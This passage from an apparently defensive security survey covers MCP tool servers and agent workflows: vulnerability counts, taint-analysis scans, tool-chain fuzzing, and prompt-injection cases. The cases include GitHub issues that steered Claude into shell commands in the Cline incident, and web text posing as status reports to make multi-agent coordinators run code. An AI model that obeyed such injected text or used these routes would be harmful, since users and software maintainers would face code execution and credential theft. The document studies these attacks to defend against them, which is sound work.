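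A sandbox takes more work to run than a code checker, slows each job down, and blocks some legitimate programs, such as one that has to download today's exchange rates. It also can't protect whatever the operator puts inside it. Park shows that hostile code in ChatGPT's sandbox could keep running in the background and replace the links in documents the user uploaded later in the session. Files and text from a sandbox therefore need the same suspicion as the code that went in, especially if the next tool in the chain will open them.

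## Counts of disclosed flaws and scans of tool servers

Researchers found the flaws described so far one at a time, usually by examining a particular product. To learn how common such flaws are, others have collected public reports and scanned the code of thousands of MCP servers. Their results range from 0.3% to 86% of servers, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

### Two collections of disclosed flaws

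For *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, three researchers at Visa and Palo Alto Networks searched the CVE catalogue for "MCP" and "Model Context Protocol", covering January 2025 to February 2026. They discarded most of the results because "MCP" has other meanings in chip packaging, Linux drivers and healthcare.

| Step | Records left |
|---|---|
| Search by keyword | 119 |
| Drop duplicates and reserved or rejected entries | 108 |
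| Drop entries in which MCP means something else | 36 |
| Drop entries that mention the protocol only in passing | 28 |
| Drop incomplete or unconfirmed entries | 24 |

Of the 24 flaws, seven are command injection, five are path traversal and four are remote code execution. Together these 16 make up two thirds of the total. The researchers traced 18 of the 24 to insufficient input validation, but the two groups only partly overlap. For example, they blamed a command execution flaw in Flowise, an agent builder, on weak authorisation, which stricter checks on the command text would not have fixed.

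They also rate 21 of the flaws (88%) as high or critical. Two of these are the Git server flaws that the official records score as medium. Counting those two as medium lowers the share to 79%.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* has a larger collection of 53 flaws in 45 open-source servers. The researchers, from Tongji University, searched the US vulnerability database and kept 35 of the 116 entries it returned. They found the other 18 flaws, about a third of the total, by reading 147 security-related issues filed with popular server projects, so a count of database entries alone would have missed them.

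Of the 53 flaws, 43 (81%) are taint-style, meaning that untrusted input reaches a sink unchecked. Command injection, path traversal and code injection account for 38 of these (72% of all 53 flaws), and the rest include a few SQL injection and SSRF flaws. The other ten involve unauthorised access or DNS rebinding, in which a web page gets a visitor's browser to contact a server on the visitor's own machine. Attackers can trigger 13 of the 53 flaws while an application is registering tools, before the model has called any of them, so checking the arguments of a tool call would come too late to stop those attacks.

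The two collections have similar proportions but very different totals. Both searches covered public records up to February 2026 and returned almost the same number of raw results. The Visa and Palo Alto researchers kept 11 flaws in servers (their other 13 were in client programs and developer kits), while the Tongji researchers kept 35. Sun and colleagues, who searched with more keywords and also used GitHub's advisories, kept 63. Much of the gap probably comes from how strictly each team screened the records, so the Visa and Palo Alto researchers' 24 flaws are only a sample of those made public.

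### How developers repaired them

Developers had repaired 41 of the 53 flaws in the Tongji collection. They switched to a safer implementation in 19 cases (46.3%), added sanitisation in 17 (41.5%), removed the feature in three, and moved it into an isolated environment in two.

Support for the claim about validation and sanitisation depends on what those words cover. Sanitisation alone accounts for fewer than half of the repairs, but including safer implementations raises the share to 36 of 41, or 88%. Including them seems reasonable when the change is something like parameterisation, which does the same job as sanitisation more reliably. The figures also cover only the repairs developers chose, and many flaws can be repaired in more than one way.

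Sun and colleagues saw three common defences in the server code they examined: passing arguments separately, using allowlists, and resolving paths before checking them. They consider passing arguments separately the strongest.

Forty-one of the 53 flaws had repairs, but four of those repairs (9.8%) left the flaw exploitable. The other 12 flaws had no repair, so 16 (30%) were apparently still open. Repairs took an average of 37.3 days from the first public report. The unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended.

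The average repair changed 203.6 lines of code across 3.3 files. The researchers take this as a reason to guide the model through tool descriptions instead, as they do in their own defence experiment. But a few large rewrites can raise an average, and some repairs are small, such as adding the missing path comparison to Anthropic's Git server.

### How taint analysis finds a flaw

Public reports depend on someone having looked at the right piece of code. Taint analysis automates much of that search. Here is a simplified tool for reading meeting notes:

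```python
def read_note(name):             # source: the model supplies the name
    path = NOTES + "/" + name    # the path is now tainted too
    return open(path).read()     # sink: this opens a file
```

A static taint analysis examines the program's code without running it. It marks `name` as tainted because the value comes from outside. The second line builds `path` from `name`, so the analysis marks `path` as tainted too. The third line passes `path` to `open`, which is on the analyst's list of sinks, so the analysis raises an alert. In a real server, a value may pass through many functions and files before reaching the sink, and the analysis follows it through each one.

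A developer could repair the tool by changing the second line:

```python
    path = resolve_inside(NOTES, name)
```

Suppose `resolve_inside` finds the file's real location and rejects anything outside the notes folder. The tool is now safe, but the tainted value still flows to `open`, so the analysis raises a false alarm unless it treats `resolve_inside` as a sanitiser, a step that makes the value safe. Analysts therefore describe the sanitisers they expect for each kind of sink, and the analysis stops following a value once it has passed through a suitable one.

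This kind of analysis generally recognises a sanitiser by its name or form, without proving that the code is correct. An analysis that accepted any comparison between a path and the permitted folder would have missed the faulty prefix check in Anthropic's Filesystem server. Such analysis can also flag a route through the code that no real input could take. Running the program can show whether an alert is real, but only for the inputs tested.

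The research tools LLMSmith and AgentFuzz looked for such flaws in agents before the large scans of MCP servers. According to the Tongji researchers, this work showed that inputs written by a language model can trigger unsafe data flows in agent frameworks and applications. Sun and colleagues say AgentFuzz uses agents to automatically find taint-style flaws in other agents.

### A scan of 39,884 repositories

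Sun and colleagues applied taint analysis to MCP servers on a much larger scale. They collected 47,647 public repositories and removed those that weren't servers or weren't written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript, which left 39,884.

The VIPER-MCP system treats tool arguments as sources and looks for paths from them to sinks, which are functions that run commands, open files or send web requests. When it finds a path, it identifies the tool that contains the suspicious code by finding the smallest function around the point where the tainted value enters. It then starts the server with monitoring on the sinks and has an agent try to trigger the flaw. It counts an alert as a confirmed flaw only if the hostile value reaches the sink and has an effect the system can observe.

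This process confirmed 106 new flaws, 67 of which had received CVE numbers by the time of the paper. In a sample of 500 servers, a complete run took about 15 minutes per server on average, which is short enough for a developer to test a server before each release.

To measure the system's errors, Sun and colleagues assembled 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had examined and judged free of such flaws.

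| Scanner | Clean servers wrongly flagged | Flawed servers missed |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 0% | 7.7% |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 43.1% | 63.8% |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 24.6% | 73.1% |

MCPSafetyScanner probes a running server without using its code as a guide, and Cisco's scanner relies mainly on tool descriptions. Both flagged harmless tools simply because they could do powerful things, and both missed flaws visible only in the code.

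The 7.7% figure understates how often VIPER-MCP misses flaws, since 67 of the 130 flawed servers were in the test set only because VIPER-MCP had already found their flaws. The ten servers it missed had kinds of flaw that it doesn't check for, such as SQL injection, so all ten must have been among the other 63. It therefore missed 10 of the 63 servers whose flaws other people had found, or about 16%.

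Even that figure applies only to servers that the researchers could run. Some servers in the large scan depended on unavailable outside services, so 106 is best read as a minimum.

### When the model rewrites an argument

Sun and colleagues noticed that models often changed odd-looking arguments before passing them to a tool. A model might replace a strange project number with an ordinary one, or escape a stray quotation mark. These changes can accidentally protect a flawed tool, which raises the question of whether a more careful model could make up for a missing check.

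The researchers tested five models in two roles on the 130 flawed servers to see how much the choice of model mattered. An analysis model wrote and assessed the tests, and a calling model acted as the agent that used the tools. With the strongest analysis model, GPT-5.4-mini, the system triggered flaws in 83 to 88 of the 130 servers, depending on the calling model.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the analysis model, it refused to write most of the tests, and the system triggered flaws in no more than two servers. When it was the calling model and GPT-5.4-mini did the analysis, it triggered flaws in 83. Its refusals to plan attacks evidently did little to stop it from passing on harmful arguments that another model had planned.

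All five were small or open-weight models, and today's strongest models might do better. But the narrow range suggests that developers shouldn't rely on the calling model to clean its own arguments.

### Missing checks and faulty checks

Taint analysis can mistake a faulty check for a working one, so it helps to look for both missing and faulty checks. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for file access in *My Credentials, Please*. They listed 21,097 MCP servers from nine registries and obtained static analysis results for 4,292 of them, using a language model to read the code.

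The analysis raised 10,304 file-path alerts on 2,818 servers (66%). About 36% of the alerts concerned a missing check. Another 62% fell under rules for weak defences, such as prefix comparisons, denylists and checks subject to a race before the file is opened.

The researchers then tested selected tools by placing a fake credential outside the area that each tool should be able to reach. Every candidate went through three runs:

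1. Without a sandbox, the hostile request had to expose the fake credential.
2. Inside a sandbox, an ordinary request had to work.
3. Inside the same sandbox, the hostile request had to fail.

They confirmed 150 cases, 14 of them from other evidence, such as a file that the tool had written. In 38 of the 150, about a quarter, the attack got past a check that the tool already had. The rest apparently had no check. Among the alerts, however, faulty checks outnumbered missing ones, partly because a single repository can produce many similar alerts.

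The sandbox stopped the attack in all 150 cases, but this is weak evidence of how well sandboxes work in general, because any case it failed to stop would have failed the third run and been excluded from the 150.

Python servers were more likely to lack a check, while Node.js servers more often had a faulty one. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to MCP's TypeScript developer kit, which has no built-in function for keeping paths inside a folder, so developers write their own. They recommend adding such a function to the kit.

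The main uncertainty is where each tool's permitted area ends. A language model drafted these boundaries from the tool's description and settings, and the researchers did not measure their accuracy. If a boundary was too narrow, legitimate access could look like a flaw.

### Alerts that people checked by hand

In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis on 222 Python servers and found at least one weakness in 191 (86%). They included only projects with more than 100 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like.

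Most of the 15,962 alerts had little to do with file paths or commands. Missing authorisation accounted for 30% of them, exposure of sensitive information for 16% and missing authentication for 15%. Path traversal alerts appeared in 82 of the 222 projects, or 37%.

A missing login is serious on a public server but may be normal on one that runs only on its user's own computer. The accuracy of the alerts is also uncertain. Kumar and colleagues used a language model to draft 54 of their search queries and tested that the queries ran properly, but a query that runs properly can still flag harmless code.

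*Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser, gives an idea of how many alerts remain after closer review. Working for the security company TrendAI, they had an AI agent search about 19,000 MCP server repositories, then narrowed down the results.

| Stage | Possible flaws |
|---|---|
| First search by an AI agent | 17,558 |
| After the same model reviewed its own results | Just over 15,000 |
| Random sample for closer study | 2,287 |
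| Kept by a different model | 438 |
| Confirmed by people | 93 |

Of the sampled alerts, 4.1% led to a confirmed flaw. More than half of the 438 alerts that people reviewed were wrong because the model had failed to account for the surrounding code. For example, it flagged SQL injection as a way for an attacker to change a database when the tool already let its users make such changes.

Oliveira and Fiser estimate that about 770 repositories contain an exploitable flaw by taking 4.1% of 19,000. But the 4.1% is a share of alerts, not repositories. Applying it to the roughly 15,000 alerts gives about 610 flaws, in at most 610 repositories. The true number could be higher because nobody checked the 1,849 sampled alerts that the second model had rejected.

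Of the 93 confirmed flaws, 26% were SQL injection, 22.5% were remote code execution and 19% were path traversal. File and code execution flaws made up a smaller share of these than of the disclosed flaws, which suggests that the mix depends partly on how people search for flaws. TrendAI advises users to judge servers by their security controls, regardless of popularity or verification status.

### Servers on the public internet

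Testing live servers can show how they are set up in practice, which scanning source code can't. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, identified 640 internet-reachable servers in July 2026, tested 414 of them and verified 68 flaws by hand, including SQL injection, SSRF and path traversal.

The same study found 687 instances of tools that appeared to run shell commands without requiring a login. Padilla identified them partly from their names and descriptions, so the exact number is uncertain. One server could offer several of these tools. They are dangerous by design, so stricter checks on their arguments would help little unless owners also narrowed what the tools may do. An owner could instead require a login, confine the tool to a sandbox or take it off the internet.

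Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard way to control access, though some of these used other methods, such as access keys. In the one round of measurement that recorded open access separately, 106 of 464 servers let people call tools without credentials.

Padilla produced these results alone, using automated tests whose overall accuracy is unknown, but checked the 68 flaws individually. The set of servers also changed quickly, with 193 of the 464 found on 21 July unreachable three days later.

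### Why the results differ so much

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | New flaws that an agent triggered | 106 in 39,884 repositories (at most 0.3% of them) |
| Oliveira and Fiser | Alerts that people confirmed | 93 of 2,287 alerts (4.1%) |
| Padilla | Flaws verified on live servers | 68 across 414 servers (at most 16% of them) |
| Ananto and colleagues | Servers with a verified bug in a tool | 118 of 273 servers (43%) |
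| Huang and colleagues | Servers with a static alert about file paths | 2,818 of 4,292 servers (66%) |
| Kumar and colleagues | Servers with any static alert | 191 of 222 servers (86%) |

Much of the difference comes from the standard of proof. Kumar and colleagues counted a server if the analysis found one suspicious pattern in its code, while Sun and colleagues counted a server only after completing an attack on it.

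The 43% from Ananto and colleagues falls between these extremes. Their system, ToFu, called the tools directly, so it didn't have to get an agent to pass on a hostile argument. Its 74 types of test also covered other kinds of bugs, such as ones that let a caller forge log entries.

Divya (2026), in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*, explains that ToFu found 253 distinct bugs, which together affect 343 tools. There are more tools than bugs presumably because several tools can share the same faulty code. Divya also notes that the tests show tools breaking their own stated rules but do not confirm an attack on every system that uses them.

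The percentages also depend on which servers each team scanned. Sun and colleagues scanned nearly every public project they could find, including many that may be unfinished or abandoned. Ananto and colleagues tested 273 projects, and Kumar and colleagues looked only at popular ones. A user therefore can't take any of these percentages as the chance that a particular server is unsafe.

### What "most" can mean

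The counts of disclosed flaws support one version of the claim fairly well, namely that better input handling could repair most known flaws of these kinds. About three quarters of the flaws in the smaller collection came from insufficient input validation, and 81% of those in the larger one involved untrusted input reaching a sink.

It doesn't follow that better input handling would stop most attacks. The share of attacks it prevents is

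*P* = *a*₁*s*₁ + *a*₂*s*₂ + …

where each *a* is the share of attacks that use a particular route, and *s* is the fraction of those attacks that the checks stop. A collection of flaws shows how many weaknesses people have reported on each route, but not how often attackers use it.

Suppose strict checks would stop every attack on 80% of known flaws and none on the rest. If attackers used all the flaws equally often, the checks would stop 80% of attacks. But if half of all attacks went through shell tools that work as intended, and so aren't listed as flaws, the checks would stop only 40%.

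Counts of disclosed flaws do not necessarily reflect which flaws attackers exploit. Some of the Langflow flaws that attackers exploited came from weak access control, and a scan for unsafe tool arguments could have missed them.

Attackers can also switch to another route when one closes, so an attacker who can reach several repaired tools needs only one failed repair. In the Tongji collection, 90.2% of repairs worked. If an agent relied on five repaired tools, and each repair independently had that chance of working, the chance that all five worked would be 0.902⁵, or about 60%.

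This calculation still treats each tool separately, as most of these scans do, whereas *ChainFuzzer* tests several tools together.

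## Tests of long workflows with several tools and actors

A tool that is safe by itself can still receive a dangerous value from another tool. Agents routinely take a value from one program, save it, read it again days later and pass it to a program by a different developer. The value may do no harm until the last step, so testing each tool separately can miss the problem.

### How a harmless value becomes dangerous

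Suppose a contractor uploads a file called `R&D plan.txt` to a project folder, and an agent passes the name to four tools.

| Tool | How it treats the name | Result |
|---|---|---|
| File reader | As the name of a file | Opens the file |
| Database tool with a placeholder | As a value to store | Stores the name |
| Tool that pastes the name into a web query | Takes `&` as the start of a new field | Asks for a file called `R` |
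| Tool that pastes the name into a shell command | Takes `&` as the end of a command | Tries to run the rest as a second command |

Sanitising the name once, on arrival, can't fix this, because each tool needs a different conversion. A backslash before the `&` would protect the shell, but the file reader would then look for a file with a backslash in its name. Each tool therefore has to convert the name itself, once it is clear which program will read it.

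Text can also lose its provenance, the record of where it came from, when an agent saves it to a file. Suppose one agent reads the contractor's notes and saves a summary, and a second agent opens the summary the next day. The file system records that the first agent wrote the file, but not that one of its sentences came from a contractor, so the second agent may treat the summary as an internal document.

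Paraphrasing removes even more of the evidence of where text came from. Ordinary software can carry a taint mark as it copies text, but a language model writes new text. If the notes give a new folder for the budget, the model may write "Budget location:" followed by the new path, and no copied sentence remains to carry the mark. To be safe, a system can mark everything the model writes after it reads untrusted text, but most of the agent's output soon carries the mark, and a check that refuses marked values then blocks ordinary work. The controlled experiments in the next section test systems that track origins more finely.

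Developers also make assumptions about who checks the data. The developer of the file reader may expect the host application to filter hostile requests, while the host's developer expects every tool to validate its inputs. The second agent's developer may assume that someone checked the summary before saving it.

### What 30 handoffs do to a 2% miss rate

Suppose a workflow has 30 handoffs, and a filter at each one misses 2% of attacks. If an attacker makes one attempt at every handoff and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is

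1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

| Handoffs | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 30 | 45% |
| 100 | 87% |

To keep the total at 2% over 30 handoffs, each filter could miss only about one attack in 1,500.

The calculation assumes 30 separate attempts, where one success is enough, as when an agent reads 30 web pages that each contain an attack. Checking the same value more than once lowers the risk. If a hostile value had to pass two independent filters, and each missed 2% of attacks, only 0.04% would get past both.

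Misses by real filters are rarely independent. If all 30 handoffs use the same filter and the attacker repeats the same text, the filter will probably miss every copy or catch every copy, so the chance of at least one miss stays close to 2%. However the misses are related, that chance must lie between 2% and 60% (30 times 2%).

Even those limits depend on the 2% figure, which won't hold against an attacker who can test attacks against the filter in advance and use one that it misses. A first miss can also make later ones more likely, because text that has passed through a trusted agent looks more trustworthy to the next agent.

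The chance of harm is the chance that a hostile value reaches the final sink multiplied by the chance that the sink's check misses it. If a file tool correctly refuses every path outside its folder, the second probability is zero for those paths, so the number of handoffs doesn't matter. However, every sink needs such a check, and the check must be able to detect the harm. A path check can't detect harm involving files inside the permitted folder.

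### ChainFuzzer's tests of tool chains

*ChainFuzzer*, published in March 2026 by researchers at Sun Yat-sen University, tested how often tools in real agent applications combine in dangerous ways. The researchers chose 20 popular open-source applications with 998 tools between them. Their system works in four steps:

1. It searches the tools' code for sinks that a tool's inputs can influence. It found them in 199 tools.
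2. It works backwards to find other tools that could supply those inputs, either directly or through a saved file or database record. A language model then discards chains that make no sense for a real task, which left 2,388.
3. It writes a prompt for each chain and revises it until the agent runs the whole chain five times in a row. This worked for 2,213 chains.
4. It puts a hostile input into the user's message or into content that a tool reads, and monitors the sink.

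The system confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them (83%) needed several tools. Of the 365, 121 were command injection, 97 SSRF, 79 code injection, 45 SQL injection and 23 template injection. The sinks did not include file access, so the study gives no rate for path traversal.

The agents ran on GPT-5.1, which often refused or weakened hostile inputs. To measure how much protection this gave, the researchers ran 500 trials on 100 of the confirmed flaws. The original inputs triggered the flaw in 18.2% of trials, and altered versions did so in 88.6%. The 88.6% rate would probably be lower for flaws in general, because the sample contained only flaws that the system had already triggered. Still, the gap is good evidence that a model's refusals can't replace a check in the tool.

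The count of 365 flaws is harder to convert into everyday risk. For 225 of them, the researchers assumed a malicious user, who is a serious threat to a shared online service but not to someone running an agent on their own laptop. The other 140 involved hostile outside content. The researchers also revised their prompts, which raised the share of runs in which the agent followed the intended chain from 27% to 95%. An attacker who controls only a web page can't revise the user's request in this way.

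Some of the flaws may also be intended behaviour. In the study's main example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. The last tool is meant to run files, so it has no rule for telling a good patch from a malicious one. Sun and colleagues left such tools out of their scan of MCP servers, but *ChainFuzzer* does not exclude them.

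The results are strong evidence against checking only at the entrance to a workflow, but not against checking at the sink, where all 365 flaws end. Only 199 tools contain sinks, so each accounts for almost two flaws on average, and one good repair could close several routes. The researchers recommend checks at tool boundaries and sinks, although they did not test any repairs. They suggest replacing free-form commands with fixed templates, limiting web requests to approved hosts, and letting tools exchange only structured values that carry a record of their origin.

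### Agents that read public bug reports

On GitHub, a site for sharing code, almost anyone can submit a bug report or request, called an issue, to a public project. GitHub Actions runs automated jobs in response to events in a project, such as a new issue. A project's workflow file lists the steps, many of which use ready-made components called actions. Some actions now call a language model or run an agent.

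*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a stranger's text enters an agentic workflow. One example comes from the project for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The workflow put the title and text of each new issue into a prompt instructing Codex to choose suitable labels. A second job then read Codex's answer and applied the labels with GitHub's command-line program.

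The stranger's text could do harm in two ways. In what Wang and colleagues call Prompt-to-Agent, the agent follows instructions in the issue and misuses its own tools. In Prompt-to-Script, the text influences the agent's answer and an ordinary script acts on that answer, so the attack can work even if the model has no tools.

The scanner TaintAWI follows public text into prompts and treats whatever the model then writes as tainted. Its developers ran it on 13,392 workflows and published the results in May 2026. It reported 519 flaws, and the developers judged 496 exploitable after reviewing each by hand. Of these, 419 were Prompt-to-Script and 103 were Prompt-to-Agent, with 26 counted as both. About 62% could cause a shell command or another tool to run. Many of the rest allowed only changes on GitHub, such as a wrong label or an unwanted comment.

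Manual review is weaker evidence than a completed attack, but of the 26 project maintainers who had replied by publication, 24 had acknowledged or fixed the problem.

#### Partial checks and copied templates

An official example for Google's Gemini agent shows how a workflow can validate one value but not another. Gemini returned an issue number and the labels to put on that issue. The script checked the labels, but not whether the number belonged to one of the issues Gemini had been asked to sort. A stranger could therefore open an issue that changed the labels on someone else's. Google has since corrected the example, which more than 100 other workflows had adopted in the same or a similar form.

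GitHub's own template for summarising issues had a more serious flaw. It pasted the model's summary into a shell command before the shell parsed it, so a quotation mark in the summary could end the intended text and make the shell run the rest as commands. GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026 by passing the summary to the shell in a variable, but 93 of the workflows that TaintAWI reported still contained the older version. Each project has to fix its own copy because copies don't update automatically.

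#### Built-in limits on who can start an agent

Only 21 of the 1,033 actions examined had an explicit setting for who could trigger them. The share is still only about 3% after excluding the roughly 300 actions that turned out not to use a language model. Some of the most popular actions are among the 21.

| Action | Setting for who can trigger it | Workflows using it | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
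| Anthropic's claude-code-action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 |
| OpenAI's codex-action | Yes | 492 | 14 |
| Google's run-gemini-cli | No | 244 | 31 |
| GitHub's ai-inference | No | 795 | 393 |

The setting explains only part of the contrast. GitHub's action mostly appears in simple workflows that summarise strangers' issues, and many of those share the faulty template. Better evidence comes from the 881 workflows in which public text could reach a prompt or a script. A limit built into the action protected 335 of them, while a limit added by the workflow's author protected only 56, and 29 had both. Developers apparently benefit from protection built into a component much more often than they build their own.

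Wang and colleagues don't count an instruction to ignore prompt injections as protection, because the model reads it alongside the hostile text. They recommend limiting who can trigger the agent and accepting only answers from a fixed list, such as the project's existing labels. They also suggest giving the agent an issue's number instead of its text and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This measure is weaker because the agent still reads text written by a stranger.

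### Clinejection

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of users. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a GitHub workflow in which Claude answered new issues. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the workflow, and Claude could run shell commands. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, described it in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026).

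The workflow could read the project's code but not change it, and it held no credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. However, it shared a cache of reusable files with the nightly release job, which did hold those credentials. An attacker who got Claude to run code could plant altered files in the cache, and the release job would restore and run them that night.

Khan tested the first step in a copy of the project, and Claude ran the test code in every attempt. He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several times to reach the company, then published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active.

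On 17 February, someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. It was available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, another open-source project, on users' machines without their consent. OpenClaw is not malicious, and Cline found no other changes to the program.

Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache around the start of February, and considers the issue workflow the thief's most obvious way in, but not a proven one. AI Incident Database's *Unknown Actor Reportedly Exploited Cline's Claude-Powered GitHub Issue-Triage Workflow* (2026) is similarly cautious about the route. The theft and the unauthorised release are well documented, so this incident is stronger evidence of real harm than a laboratory test.

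Stricter validation of the issue title would have done little, because a title can be any sentence. The shell command would also have been hard to flag, since in Khan's test it installed a package, which developers do routinely. Removing the model's access to the shell would have stopped the attack. Cline now describes giving a model a shell in such a workflow as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

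The company's other repairs deal with the later steps. Jobs that handle publishing credentials no longer use the cache, and npm releases no longer depend on a long-lived token. Each release carries a signed record of the job and code version that produced it. This record would expose a release made with a stolen token, but not one from a genuine job that had restored altered files from the cache, so keeping the cache out of these jobs is still necessary.

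### Two servers that could run code together

Anthropic's Git server had a third flaw besides the missing path comparison and the argument injection described earlier. Its `git_init` tool could create a repository in any folder on the machine. Cyata found that an attacker could use this to run code, but only if the agent also had a tool for writing files, such as Anthropic's Filesystem server or the one built into many code editors.

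The attack used a Git repository's settings file, which can name programs for Git to run while it handles files. The Filesystem server treated the file as ordinary text, and its path check accepted it because it was in a permitted folder. Git then interpreted the same text as instructions.

GitLab classifies this flaw, CVE-2025-68143, as path traversal and rates it 8.8 out of 10. A path check would block `git_init` outside the permitted folder, but it would not stop an attacker from combining `git_init` with a file tool inside that folder. Anthropic removed `git_init`, which is a more thorough fix. A file tool with access to an existing repository may still be able to change its settings, so operators should block the tool's access to the hidden `.git` folder.

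Cyata advised users to review which servers they run together, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server*. This is sensible but difficult, because ten servers form 45 pairs before counting longer chains, and the developer of one server can't know what else a user will install. It is more practical to look for a few risky combinations, especially a tool that writes files alongside one that runs programs or reads its settings from the same folder.

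### Agents that pass hostile content to each other

Some systems divide a task among several agents. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* describes a typical design in which a coordinating agent assigns work to specialised agents, which share tools and short-term memory. One agent might read web pages while another runs code. This separation appears to help with security, because the agent that reads hostile text has no dangerous tools.

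*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) demonstrates an attack that targets the messages agents use to coordinate, such as progress reports. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains text resembling a status report. The agent that reads the page passes this text on in its findings. If the coordinator mistakes it for a genuine report from the system, it may decide to run code next and assign that job to the agent that can do so.

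No agent in this chain has to accept an obviously harmful order, because the reading agent reports what was on the page and the code-running agent receives a routine request from its own coordinator. Triedman and colleagues found that the attack succeeded even when earlier kinds of prompt injection had failed against the same models and frameworks. Testing each agent separately can therefore give misleading results about the whole system.

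The paper distinguishes its attack from prompt infection, in which a hostile instruction copies itself from one agent's output to the next. A filter that looks for repeated instructions might catch an infection but miss a false status report, which works if the coordinator accepts it once.

Jacob and colleagues tested a two-model design that suggests a fix. Ordinary software could use a fixed field to record whether a task succeeded, and the coordinator could read the status only from that field. Text from the web page might still mislead the coordinator about the page's subject, but the coordinator could no longer mistake it for a message from the system. The code-running agent would also need its own sandbox, because a request from the coordinator is not evidence that the user wanted the code to run.

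### The dispute over who must validate

MCP requires servers to validate all tool inputs but doesn't specify what to validate them against, so a developer who checks only that a path is a string could claim compliance.

Under the November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a server should also explain why input failed validation, and the host should pass the explanation to the model so that it can correct the input and try again. This is useful when the model has written a date in the wrong format. It does no harm when the check is exact, because no rewording can make a path outside the allowed directory pass. With an incomplete denylist, however, a detailed explanation could help the model find a version of the blocked input that the list misses.

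#### OX Security's criticism

In April 2026, the dispute turned to an earlier step, the launch of the server. An MCP host can start a server on the same machine by running a command, then exchange messages with it through standard input and output (stdio). MCP's developer kits run whatever command is in the configuration, so an application that lets strangers edit the configuration also lets them run programs. The rule about tool inputs doesn't cover this, because no tool exists until the server has started.

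OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a critical flaw in the design of MCP. The company ran commands on six live platforms, and its reports led to at least ten CVE entries. It estimates that up to 200,000 servers are vulnerable. The true number may be lower, because a server is exposed only if untrusted input can reach its launch command, and many configurations never change after a developer writes them.

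The cases in OX Security's technical account show developers checking in the wrong place, checking too little or not checking at all:

- Letta, a platform for building agents, left stdio out of the choices on its web page. Its server still accepted stdio from anyone who altered the request.
- Flowise allowed only certain programs and removed special characters. One permitted program had an option that ran other commands.
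- Windsurf, a code editor, let its agent edit the file that lists MCP servers. A prompt injection could add an entry, and the editor would run it without asking the user.
- LangChain's MCP component passed the command on to Anthropic's developer kit unchanged, and the kit ran it.

#### Anthropic's reply and the proposed repairs

Anthropic declined to change the protocol. According to OX Security, it replied that the behaviour was by design, that the way stdio runs commands was a secure default, and that developers were responsible for sanitisation. MCP's security policy similarly lists attacks between a host and a local server the host has started among the intentional behaviours that don't count as vulnerabilities, because both may run with the same privileges. Anthropic is no longer the standard's only steward, having donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December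 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

Anthropic has a reasonable argument. The function's purpose is to start programs, and the makers of a developer kit can't know which programs an application's developer considers safe. General programming languages have similar functions, and when an application passes untrusted text to one, security researchers normally blame the application.

OX Security proposed that developers either define a list of permitted commands in advance or set an option with "unsafe" in its name before the kit would run arbitrary ones. The option would make the danger visible to developers who hadn't thought about it, though it wouldn't validate anything. The GitHub results support this kind of change, because protection built into a component reached six times as many workflows as protection that workflow authors added.

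However, a change to the protocol would protect applications only once they installed the new version, so OX Security goes too far when it claims that one change would instantly protect every project that depends on the protocol. A list of permitted programs would also fail, as Flowise's did, unless it specified the exact arguments each program could take.

#### Duties of hosts and users

According to the security company Cantina, MCP's rules require a host that offers one-click installation of local servers to show the exact command, identify it as potentially dangerous and get the user's explicit approval. Windsurf's behaviour shows why this matters on a personal computer. The rule is much less useful on a public web platform, where the person approving the command may be the attacker. There, the platform's developer has to prevent visitors from supplying commands at all.

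Users can't safely assume that an official server has had a full security review. The notice for Anthropic's Git and Filesystem server repository describes the servers as educational examples, "not as production-ready solutions", and excludes them from the project's bug bounty (Model Context Protocol). Yet people use these servers for real work, and developers copy their code.

Government advice has moved closer to OX Security's view. Forkast, a news site, reports that the US National Security Agency's May 2026 guidance and its June joint advisory with CISA both treat stdio and optional authentication as structural risks in MCP.

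The disagreement is partly about blame, and a defender doesn't have to settle it. Each party has information that the others lack. The tool's author knows how the sink will use a value, the host has the user's request, and the operator knows which servers run together. The makers of the developer kit have none of this information, but they choose the defaults that thousands of projects inherit. Before connecting a new server, an operator can list every sink the agent could reach and find the code that checks each one. If nobody can point to that code, the operator should assume that the check doesn't exist.

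## Controlled experiments on defences

An operator who finds a sink without a check can add one, but can also start by cleaning the text that reaches the model, warning the model about risky calls, or having a separate program approve each call. Controlled experiments can compare these options, but they have to include ordinary tasks as well as attacks, because otherwise a useless agent that refuses every request would get a perfect score.

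Many of these experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates tools for email, banking, travel, file storage and workplace messaging. Each test hides an attack in something the agent will read, such as an email, then records whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent finished the user's task. Because these are mostly office tools and not shells, the results are only indirect evidence about RCE.

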